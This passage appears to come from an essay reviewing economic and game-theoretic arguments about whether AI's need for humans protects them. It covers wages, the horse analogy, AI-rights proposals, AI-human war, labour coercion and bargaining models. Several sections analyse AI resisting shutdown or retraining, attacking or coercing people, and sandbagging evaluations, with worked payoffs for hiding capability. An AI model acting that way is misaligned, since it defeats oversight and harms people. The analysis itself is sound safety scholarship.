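Matthew Barnett's argument that wages could fall very low also rests on fixed resources. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what people need to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years.

Barnett uses a standard formula for output, which is easier to follow with numbers:

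output = labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. Barnett worries about this in the short term, because companies can copy AI much faster than they can build railways. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages only halve, and doubling productivity would fully restore them.

However, land becomes about 500 times as expensive in the second case, even before productivity doubles. A worker whose wage had only halved could struggle to afford anything grown on rented land, unless technology greatly reduced the land needed to feed a person. A family that owned a farm would be rich. So the same figures can support both Barnett's fear about wages and Restrepo's expectation that people will earn more from the other things they own.

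In the past, hunger put a floor under wages, because when pay fell too low, people died and workers became scarcer. Barnett points out that AI would remove this floor. Wages could fall to the cost of the energy an AI needs to do the work, which may be less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

Barnett expects technological progress to keep wages up for many years and thinks they will probably fall once it slows. Progress must slow eventually, because even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the distant future but offers little support for the guess about wages over the next 20 years, which depend mostly on whether AI spreads faster than the factories, roads and power plants it works with.

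Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because people can also live on investments and other income. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company with an interest in automating work. The prediction may be right for people who own shares, but people who own nothing would have to rely on others' generosity or on tax-funded support. And if AI systems owned the capital, as Smith worries they might, the profits might not go to people at all.

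### The last human task

Economists who expect people to keep well-paid work often compare production to a chain with a weak link. A restaurant with an excellent chef and a filthy kitchen is a bad restaurant, and a better chef won't help much. Michael Kremer developed this idea in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to AI. In their model, a product's quality is the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. For example, suppose the quality of a task done by the worker equals the number of hours spent on it. A worker with six hours and three tasks spends two hours on each, and the result is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has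 three hours for each of the others, and the result rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. If a machine takes over a second task, also at a quality of 2, the worker spends all six hours on the last one, and the result is 2 × 2 × 6 = 24.

Each machine makes the worker more valuable and harder to replace. Replacing the worker with a third machine of quality 2 would lower the result from 24 to 8, so the employer has no reason to buy one. Radiology gives the idea some support. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, yet almost a decade later American hospitals were still short of them. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and talk to patients.

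Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do exaggerate how many people it will displace. *O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites their paper as a reason to doubt that labour's share of income will collapse. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have used weak links to explain why economic growth might accelerate only slowly even if automation is rapid.

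The value of human work could still collapse later. If a machine can do the last task at quality 6, the employer gets 24 without the worker. Restrepo's model also has essential tasks that limit output, but AI eventually learns to do all of them. High pay for the last human task gives companies a strong reason to automate it, as Cotra argued about technicians in chip factories.

The gains may also go to a small group. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that optimists tend to assume most workers have the experience and judgement that make them valuable alongside AI. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that when automation makes expertise less important, employment in an occupation can rise while wages fall. Job counts alone therefore can't show whether human work is keeping its value.

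A weak link would be as much of a problem for an AI with its own goals as for a company. But Cotra warned that such an AI might need only a small group of helpers.

### New work, and work people want from people

People may also find new things to do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that automation takes tasks away from workers while other innovations create tasks that people do better than machines. Wages and employment hold up if the new tasks arrive quickly enough. About 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940, according to David Autor and colleagues.

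Korinek and Suh do not deny this, but they think new jobs combine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing, reading the result and judging it, all of which people could do long before chatbots existed. An AI that can perform all the basic tasks can also perform the new combinations, so a new job helps workers only until AI can do it. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, adds that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Technology created them in the past because people were the scarce part of production.

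Work that customers want a person to do is more promising. *What remains scarce after AGI (2026)*, an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. A concert or a conversation with a priest may be worth more because a human being provides it. Chess fans already watch grandmasters play, even though software on a phone can beat them.

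Such a preference could keep wages high even if it covered only a small part of spending. Suppose an economy's income is 100 and workers receive 60. AI then raises income to 10,000, and people spend 5 per cent of it on things only humans can provide. Workers now receive 500, more than eight times as much as before, though their share has fallen from 60 to 5 per cent. Labour's share stays above zero as long as spending on human work keeps pace with income.

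Restrepo thinks enough computing power could overcome the preference for humans in most cases. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew you perfectly, never got tired and worked as well as the best therapists. The question is fair for therapy, where people want to get better, but less convincing for a friend's wedding speech. An AI could write a better speech, but that wouldn't make the guests want to hear it from a machine.

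Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to reserve for people "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. They warn that human judges might become hard to justify if AI judges were clearly fairer, and that a robot priest might imitate a person so well that nobody noticed. Reserving enough jobs could keep wages growing, but with an increasing loss of output. In a simulation where a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

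None of this gives an AI with its own goals a reason to hire a singer, unless it wants to sell the tickets.

### What happened to the horses

Economists have long compared workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose steeply in the 60 years before 1900, reaching about 21 million. It rose even as railways took over long-distance transport, because horses were needed to carry the extra goods and passengers to and from stations. In the O-ring model's terms, the railways made the last few miles more valuable, and horses were the best way to cover them.

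Then trucks, cars and tractors took over the last few miles and the ploughing. The number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960. A horse still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its keep. Farmers had been using roughly a quarter of the country's cropland to feed horses and mules. Noahpinion puts more weight on the valuable city land that stables occupied and the time people spent looking after the animals. Either way, owners had more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses needed, so they bred fewer and sent many to slaughter.

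The comparison with horses supports several of the worries about wages. Working alongside machines made horses more valuable for decades, but that did not predict what would happen when machines could do the rest of their work. The decline was then fast, and new jobs did not appear in time to replace the old ones. Today people in the United States keep several million horses, mostly for riding, racing and company, the equivalent of nostalgic work.

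People differ from the horses that tractors replaced because people can own property, buy things and vote. Horses owned no land, so when a tractor made farmland more productive, the farmer kept the gain. If AI makes land or shares more valuable, the people who own them will benefit even if nobody wants their labour. The people who own AI may still want human musicians, nurses and waiters. People can also vote for taxes on AI or limits on data centres.

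These differences matter most if people own AI and the law still binds its owners. Even then, the differences would not help everyone equally, since many people own little and have only a vote. If AI systems had goals of their own and controlled the land, factories and power plants, people would be much closer to the horses' position, because their property and votes would protect them only as long as somebody could make the AI obey the law.

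## When does needing someone lead to trade, and when to force?

Farmers needed horses, but they owned them instead of trading with them. An AI that needed people's work, land or electricity would also have a reason to secure them, but it could do so by paying, by seizing the land or electricity, or by forcing people to work.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case that trade could be the best choice for both sides. The paper considers AIs that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can predict what people will do, and are strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

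### Why each side would attack

Under present law, such an AI would belong to the company that made it. If the AI shared 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would do better with a replacement that shared 80 per cent, so it would have a reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so the AI would have a reason to resist. The police, and perhaps the army, would then side with the company, so the AI might have to fight them as well as its owner.

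In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. An attack is anything meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so switching the AI off counts as one. The results are worth the following amounts to each side:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

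If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The exact figures are unimportant, but their order reflects the assumptions that fighting destroys things and that attacking is better than being the only one who doesn't.

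Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose that under this right, people can still make the AI work for them but have to treat it a little better. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

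This peace is fragile. If the two sides had only 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. They could also take the right away later, and the AI would know that.

The example is also a warning, because if we swap the two sides, it describes an AI that forces people to work for it and treats them just well enough to prevent a revolt. Such an AI would need people and be at peace with them, but it would not be trading with them.

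### How contracts could change the game

Ordinary buyers and sellers face a smaller version of the same problem. Once the goods arrive, the buyer would gain most by keeping the money too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If there are no courts, neither side risks the exchange and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, the cheat pays damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, less than the 3 from an honest exchange.

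People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make enforceable contracts about smaller things, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. An attack would end this trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, both will have 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than either could have won by attacking.

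The AI would also need the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take its earnings, and the right to sue people who harmed it. Salib and Goldstein use the historian Pieter Emmer's account of the Portuguese Inquisition to show what can happen without such protection. The Inquisition took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims, many of them merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal because they could not collect a debt from somebody in prison. Portugal needed its merchants, but the Inquisition profited from robbing them, and the king could do little to stop it.

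The proposal does not give AIs every right that people have. Salib and Goldstein would not let them copy themselves or improve their own abilities without supervision, because a sudden growth in their power could make attacking worthwhile again.

### Is trade worth more than winning?

The figure of 1,667 exchanges depends on counting distant gains as fully as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. The result is the same if there is a one in 1,000 chance after every exchange that trade will end for good. An AI that expected to stop needing people fairly soon would have to take the chance of trade ending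 into account.

The model also treats the gain from attacking as a one-time sum. But an AI that defeated people could keep using their land, mines and power plants. If these produced 4 for the AI in the time one exchange produces 3, no number of exchanges would make trade the better choice. Repetition favours peace only if people contribute more than the AI could get by using their resources itself, after allowing for the damage and risk of a war.

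Even when trade is worth more, each side may attack because it expects the other to. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI in the long run, trading is its best choice as long as it thinks the chance that people will attack is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth only 5,100, that limit falls to about 9 per cent, so a little suspicion could start a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible in their model. They recommend granting the rights before AIs are dangerous, because people would be giving something up, which makes the grant a believable sign that they intend to trade.

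In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggests that reputation, as well as contracts, could do much to make dealings safe. Going to court often costs more than the thing in dispute is worth, and companies treat customers well partly because customers complain in public. Salib replies that reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that it relies on law in the background. Under present law, a company that emptied its AI's digital wallet would be taking its own money.

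Filan also points out that a side that is sure of winning is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it may do better from a war than from sharing. Salib agrees. He and Goldstein write that if AIs are powerful enough to overcome people almost effortlessly, "We are dead either way", whether or not the AIs have rights. Such an AI might need nothing from people. Even an AI that could use human work might prefer to let people starve if it needed the energy that keeps them alive for its own growth.

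Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, partly because of comparative advantage. Critics reply that an AI could use its rights to gather money and weapons until it was that powerful. Salib and Goldstein admit this could make an eventual war worse, but they think the war would come sooner without rights. They would also make the rights conditional. An AI might have to report how it used its computing power and stay out of politics and the arms trade, and it might face large fines for anything that brought it closer to being uncontrollable.

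They suggest that people could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked, as retreating armies burn their own crops. Even an unreliable off switch would make an attack less attractive. These measures may well be sensible, but they protect people by letting them harm the AI, and people could do that even if the AI had no use for their work.

### Why a war could happen anyway

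Wars destroy things the two sides could have shared. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein therefore asks why AI and people might fight even if both would gain from a settlement. He uses a standard model in which two sides divide a fixed quantity of resources.

Suppose the resources are worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40, such as 55 to 45.

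Now suppose the AI believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and people believe they have a 60 per cent chance. The AI expects 56 from a war and people expect 48, so together they would need at least 104 to settle. There is only 100 to divide, so no settlement satisfies both. At least one side must be overestimating its chances, but neither knows which.

They could try to solve this by showing each other how strong they are. But a weak side also has a reason to claim to be strong, so the other side has little reason to believe such claims. A side may also be unable to prove its strength without giving up an advantage. For example, if an AI revealed a security flaw it planned to exploit, people would fix it.

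Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between people and AI. Countries that have fought before know something about each other's armies, but nobody has seen a war between people and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war, and weapons such as viruses and nerve gas might not harm a computer. People are also used to AI as an obedient tool, so they may be overconfident and see no need to bargain with it.

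War is also possible when both sides agree about their chances of winning, if those chances are changing. Suppose there are 100 units to divide this year and 100 next year. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but the AI is improving so fast that they will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. The winner of a war this year would take both years' resources, less the 20 per cent that fighting destroys, which leaves 160 units. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, war now is worth 144 units to people.

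If people wait, the AI will be able to expect 72 units from a war next year, so people will get at most 28 by agreement. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units this year, their total would be only 128, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

The AI would promise people 50 next year to prevent a war now. People would then have 150 over the two years and the AI would have 50, whereas a war now would be worth only 16 to it. Both would be better off, but nothing would make the AI keep its promise next year.

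In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent such a shift in power. Goldstein thinks AI could bring faster and larger shifts than countries have experienced, because new models sometimes gain abilities suddenly and AI may help improve itself. Some compromises would make things worse. For example, if people agreed to let an AI improve itself a little, it would have a stronger position in the next negotiation.

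A war might also be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or refrained from using nuclear weapons because each side expected the other to recognise the same limit. An AI may have no cities, territory or civilians, so there would be fewer obvious limits for both sides to recognise.

Goldstein recommends measuring AI's abilities better and capping their growth, which would address both the hidden information and the shifting power. Trade could also help. In the two-year example, people gain 16 more by fighting than by waiting. If trade this year earned them an extra 20, waiting would be worth 148 and fighting 144, so they would have no reason to attack. If trade earned them only 10, fighting would still be worth 6 more than waiting.

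### Does trade prevent war?

Salib and Goldstein cite several studies to support their claim that trade makes violence less likely. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. But countries also trade more when they are already on good terms, so in some of these studies trade may be an effect of peace rather than its cause.

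Saumitra Jha's research on Indian towns is closer to the argument about complementary limits. In medieval ports, Hindus and Muslims each needed something from the other that they could not take by force. Muslim merchants, for example, had connections across the Indian Ocean that their Hindu neighbours could not easily copy or steal. Jha found that from 1850 to 1950, long after Europeans had broken the Muslim traders' dominance, these former ports were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than comparable towns. The ports had also developed institutions that shared the gains from trade.

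The First World War is the most famous counterexample. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies depended heavily on one another. Four years later, Germany went to war with Britain, one of its best customers, and with Russia, whose largest trading partner was Germany. Some historians think German leaders wanted to fight before Russia finished modernising its army and railways, which they expected by 1917. If so, the fear of a shift in power outweighed the benefits of trade, even though Angell was right that the war would be ruinous.

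Need can also lead to war. In 1941 Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. When the United States cut off the supply that summer, Japan went to war and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence encourages peace only while a country expects trade to continue. If it expects to lose something essential, dependence gives it a reason to take what it needs. An AI that relied on people for electricity could be in Japan's position if people threatened to cut off its supply, so a threat meant to deter an attack might provoke one.

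### When workers are scarce

Oil fields are relatively easy to seize. An AI that needed people's work would have to control the people to take it by force, as landowners did under slavery and serfdom.

The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why landowners might use force when workers are scarce. Suppose free land is plentiful, and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on it. A landowner would have to pay the family at least 100 sacks to hire it, so he would gain nothing from its work. But if he can stop the family from leaving, he can let it keep 60 sacks and take 40, less the cost of catching runaways. Domar concluded that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work, but not all three.

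His main example was Russia. In the sixteenth century, Russian conquests opened up land in the south and east, and peasants left the centre to settle there. The state paid its cavalrymen with estates, which were nearly worthless without anyone to farm them. The state gradually restricted the peasants' right to leave, and a law code of 1649 tied them to their lords permanently. The peasants lost their freedom because the cavalrymen badly needed them.

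Domar knew that scarcity did not always have this effect. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold down wages and stop workers from moving, but landowners competed for workers and took in one another's runaways. Wages rose, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained why needing workers can lead to either trade or force in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer can spend money on force, which makes it harder for workers to refuse bad terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker only after a good harvest, and guards would let him cut that payment by 10. If the harvest is good 80 per cent of the time when the worker works hard, and half the time when he doesn't, the guards save the employer an average of 8 with hard work and 5 without it. Guards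 who cost 6 are therefore worth hiring only if the worker works hard.

Anything that makes hard work more valuable to the employer, such as a higher price for grain, makes force more profitable. Better alternatives for the worker make hard work more expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less of it and gains less from force.

A shortage of workers can lead to either trade or force, because it raises the price of what workers produce but may also give them better offers elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that scarcity leads to more force if it raises that price by more than it improves workers' alternatives. A later study of Britain by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman supports part of this. Until 1875, British employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended, and the study found that prosecutions increased where demand for the local industry's products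 rose.

If people's abilities became more valuable to an AI while their alternatives stayed the same, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict more force. This is a serious problem for the complementarity argument, because the AI's need helps people only if they can use it to get better terms.

### Who needs the other more?

Peaceful trade can also give one side power over the other. The economist Albert Hirschman showed this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but less than 2 per cent of Germany's was with Bulgaria. Ending the trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but little harm to Germany, so Germany could demand political favours without using force.

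Bulgaria was not losing money on this trade. Hirschman argued that a country that gains from trade stands to lose that gain if its partner stops trading. A generous partner can therefore gain more influence than a less generous one, especially if the country gives up its other customers.

The sociologist Richard Emerson described the same relationship between individuals in 1962. He wrote that one person's power over another equals the other's dependence on them. People are more dependent the more they want what the other person can provide, and less dependent the more easily they could get it elsewhere. The weaker person can therefore gain power by learning to live without it, finding another supplier, or joining with others in the same position.

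The exchanges that Salib and Goldstein hope for could create this kind of imbalance. People might come to rely on AI to provide medicine, distribute food and run the power grid, while the AI relied on a few thousand technicians. Both sides would lose if trade stopped, which favours peace. But people would lose far more, so the AI could demand a great deal before people would be better off refusing.

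### Leaving, refusing and working carefully

English labourers were in a stronger position than Russian peasants because they could go elsewhere. People working for an AI would also need an alternative, either their own land and tools or another employer. Several AIs competing for workers might provide one, but not if they agreed to return each other's runaways. A single AI that controlled most of the land could grant people the freedom to leave at no loss to itself, because they would have few other places to go.

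People who cannot leave may still be able to refuse. According to Roman tradition, Rome's common people withdrew to a hill outside the city in 494 BC, when its rulers needed them as soldiers. They returned after the rulers allowed them to elect officials who could protect them. Their refusal worked because they acted together and the rulers could not quickly find another army. A single worker on RentAHuman could not do the same, because workers there far outnumber AI agents. A group that refused would also need enough food to outlast the AI.

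Some work is also hard to obtain by force. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that threats work well for jobs that mainly require effort, such as digging, because an overseer can easily see who has stopped, but badly for jobs that require care, because frightened workers make mistakes and angry ones can do damage that is hard to trace. Slave owners in ancient Rome often let skilled slaves keep some earnings and eventually buy their freedom. But skill does not guarantee good treatment. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber while a prisoner.

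By Fenoaltea's reasoning, an AI would have more reason to pay chip factory technicians than parcel carriers, because one resentful technician could ruin a batch of wafers. Cameras and sensors might weaken the technicians' protection against force by letting the AI check their every hand movement. But an AI that understood the job well enough to notice subtle sabotage might also be close to doing it without them.

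## Does mutual need protect people once AI needs them less?

Refusing to work gives people bargaining power only while somebody needs their work. Mohseni built a simple bargaining model to find out how well off people would be as AI needed them less, and what would have to protect them once it no longer needed them at all.

### Dividing one unit of resources

In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

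1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Under this formula, each extra piece of land or energy helps people a little less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline.

AI makes resources more productive. If productivity, *s*, rises to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. Mohseni calls this share *x*_h.

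The AI's output is its capability, κ, multiplied by its share of the resources, if people get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise, it produces a fraction of that amount. The fraction, θ, measures the AI's independence, so an AI with θ = 0 produces nothing without people and an AI with θ = 1 produces just as much without them.

Suppose people need a tenth of the resources to stay productive, the AI's capability is 10 and its independence is 0.5. Working alone with all the resources, the AI produces 5. If it leaves people a quarter of the resources, it produces 7.5 and they are exactly as well off as before AI. With a slightly larger share, people would be better off than before AI, and the AI would still produce more than it could alone. The AI would never leave people more than half, because it would then produce less than it could alone.

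More generally, an AI that does not care about people will give up at most a share of 1 − θ. It can accept a deal that also leaves people better off than before AI only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of *x*_h and the share that keeps people productive).

In the example, the limit is 0.75. At θ = 0.8, the AI would produce 8 alone but only 7.5 if it left people a quarter of the resources. People would still add something to its output, but less than the AI could produce with their share of the resources. This is Mohseni's answer to the argument from comparative advantage.

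Capability does not appear in the condition. If κ were 1,000 instead of 10, an AI with θ = 0.5 would produce 500 alone and 750 with people, so working with them would still raise its output by 50%. A very capable AI could therefore have a good reason to keep people well off if it still needed them, while a much weaker AI that needed nobody would have no such reason.

### How people can lose from a deal they accept

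Even if a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose that if bargaining fails, people lose half of their baseline payoff, leaving them with 0.32, while the AI loses only their help. The model uses the standard Nash bargaining rule, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The rule gives more weight to the side with more bargaining power, which might come from being more patient or acting faster.

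With *s* = 4 and θ = 0.5, the results are:

| | People's share of resources | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100% | 0.63 |
| Deal with equal bargaining power | 26% | 0.65 |
| Deal when the AI has nearly all the bargaining power | 10% | 0.33 |
| No deal | | 0.32 |

In the third row, the AI pays people only enough to keep them working. They accept because no deal would be slightly worse, but they are about half as well off as they were before AI. This would be true even if the AI depended on them completely, just as Russian peasants were needed but did not get good terms.

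The result is less bleak if we change either of two numbers. If people lost nothing when bargaining failed, they would refuse any payoff below 0.63, and the AI would have to leave them a quarter of the resources. Alternatively, even an AI with all the bargaining power would leave people a payoff of 0.70 if they needed a share of 0.3 to stay productive, perhaps because chip engineers do good work only when they have decent schools, hospitals and cities.

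Competition between AIs would also help people while the AIs still needed them. If several AIs wanted to work with the same people, they would bid the people's share up to 1 − θ, or half of all resources in the example. But when θ reached 0.9, they would bid no more than a tenth, which is worth 0.33. AIs that were copies of one model or belonged to one company might not bid against each other.

Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but an AI that did not care about people agreed to one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the range of settings and are not probabilities, but they show how often a deal depends on bargaining power.

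People can also have leverage because they can do damage. If the AI did not need people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output to secure a quarter of the resources. Being able to destroy 30 units would be enough if the AI could produce 100, but not if it could produce 1,000. Such a bargain would not be mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

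### How much would the AI have to care?

Once an AI no longer needs or fears people, it loses something by leaving them any land, and they stay as well off as before only if it is aligned with them. In the model, the AI gives the human payoff a weight of α and its own output a weight of 1 − α. It does not care about people at α = 0 and cares only about them at α = 1.

Suppose people have the quarter of the resources that restores their baseline. A tiny increase in their share would raise their payoff at a rate of 1.47 (4 divided by *e*) and reduce the AI's output at a rate of κ. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will leave people more than this quarter only if 1.47α is greater than κ(1 − α), which means that

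α > κ / (κ + 1.47).

At κ = 10 the required weight is 0.87, and at κ = 100 it is 0.99. Greater human bargaining power would not lower these weights much, because no division of the resources could benefit both sides if the weight were below 0.80 at κ = 10 or below 0.98 at κ = 100.

These numbers depend on the units. Multiplying every human payoff by ten would lower the requirement at κ = 10 from 0.87 to 0.40 without changing anything about the world. But in any units, the required weight approaches 1 as κ grows.

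This also depends on the AI's goals. Mohseni assumes that they are insatiable, so as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become more valuable to it relative to their value to people. In runs where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people a lot of harm, the median required weight was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 when the value of its goal did not grow with capability. People could therefore coexist tolerably with a much less aligned AI if its goals were modest.

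An AI might also care about the wrong thing. If it were trained to please people, it could learn to care about their answers to satisfaction surveys. If those answers changed by only half as much as people's real payoff, an AI with a weight of 0.9 would bargain like one with a weight of about 0.82.

### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

People might foresee this and stop AI development while they still could. Suppose they have the equal deal in the table, worth 0.65, with an AI whose capability is 10. Its successor would have a capability of 100, need nobody and hold all the bargaining power. If it did not care about people, they would get only 0.32, so they should halt development.

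But halting would give up a lot of output. The present AI produces 7.4, while the successor could leave people 30 per cent of the resources, raising their payoff to 0.70, and still produce 70. Both sides would prefer this to halting, but once the successor existed, keeping its promise to share would reduce its output by 30 units, and nobody could force it to keep the promise. Goldstein uses the same problem to explain why people might start a war with AI. Here it leads them not to build the successor.

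Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt wastefully in 65 per cent of the possible futures if the AI gives no weight to their payoff. At a weight of 0.8, this rises to 86 per cent, because the AI already treats people so well that they have more to lose from its successor. The waste disappears only when the weight is above about 0.995.

To halt at the right time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. Such an AI then has an incentive to fail their tests deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and evaluators catch 60 per cent of attempts to hide capability, it gains 40 on average by hiding, so it will hide if the disadvantages of doing so amount to less than 40.

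A well-aligned AI would also sandbag if it valued continuing, so sandbagging would not be evidence of bad intentions. This result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to let an AI with low scores continue. The result is a good reason not to base the decision to halt on capability alone.

A promise that the AI could not break would solve the problem, and Mohseni recommends creating one while people can still halt development. If they wait, they will have to negotiate it with a much stronger AI. But nobody yet knows how to make a promise that would keep binding an AI that might outthink whoever enforced it.

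### Suppliers who can be undercut

Suppose an AI needs electricity to run and would pay up to £100 a day for it. Two towns can each supply all it needs, and each would have £30 a day without a deal. If one asks for £80, the other can ask for £70, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is £30. Neither town then gains anything from supplying the AI, even though the AI could not run without one of them.

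In Mohseni's model, therefore, only suppliers who cannot be undercut have leverage. The two towns would have it if they sold their electricity together, but a worker on RentAHuman has almost none. After the Black Death, competition helped English labourers instead, because landowners outbid each other to hire them.

Controlling AI through the supply of chips and data centers may preserve human leverage, but only for the people who have that control. Mohseni calculates that if 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, this group stays above its baseline, without any alignment, until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI needs an alignment weight of 0.81 even when its independence is only 0.5.

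The size of that gap comes from also assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more if bargaining failed. Without these two assumptions, the rest of the population would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The first assumption is reasonable if ordinary people can easily replace one another. In that case, whether most people stay above their baseline depends on how the small group treats them.

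### Would governments still look after people?

Something similar could happen without any bargaining between people and AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. If AI replaced people in every role in these systems, people could gradually lose control of them. This could happen even if no AI planned it and every AI did exactly what its user asked.

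In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make things for them.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who mistreats the population has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on their own relatives, but a robot army might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with one funded by oil revenue, which can be less attentive to its citizens because it does not need their taxes.

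They also warn that solving one problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their position would be much like Bulgaria's when it traded with Germany.

Voting is an obvious protection because, like a trade union, it gives people who are individually easy to replace some power as a group. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to draft laws that few people could understand. Companies would also have more money to influence politicians, and countries that kept people in charge of their economies and armies might fall behind those that did not.

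The comparison with oil is inconclusive. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that relying on oil had made them less democratic. Norway is still a democracy after finding large amounts of oil in 1969, but it was already a stable one, and its government still needs Norwegians to do nearly everything else. We therefore can't learn much from oil-rich countries about a state that doesn't need its people at all.

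Governments also spend large sums on people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. Pensioners can vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So contributing to the economy is not the only way to get help from a state. But the money still comes from an economy that depends on human workers, who could strike or vote the government out if it abandoned their parents.

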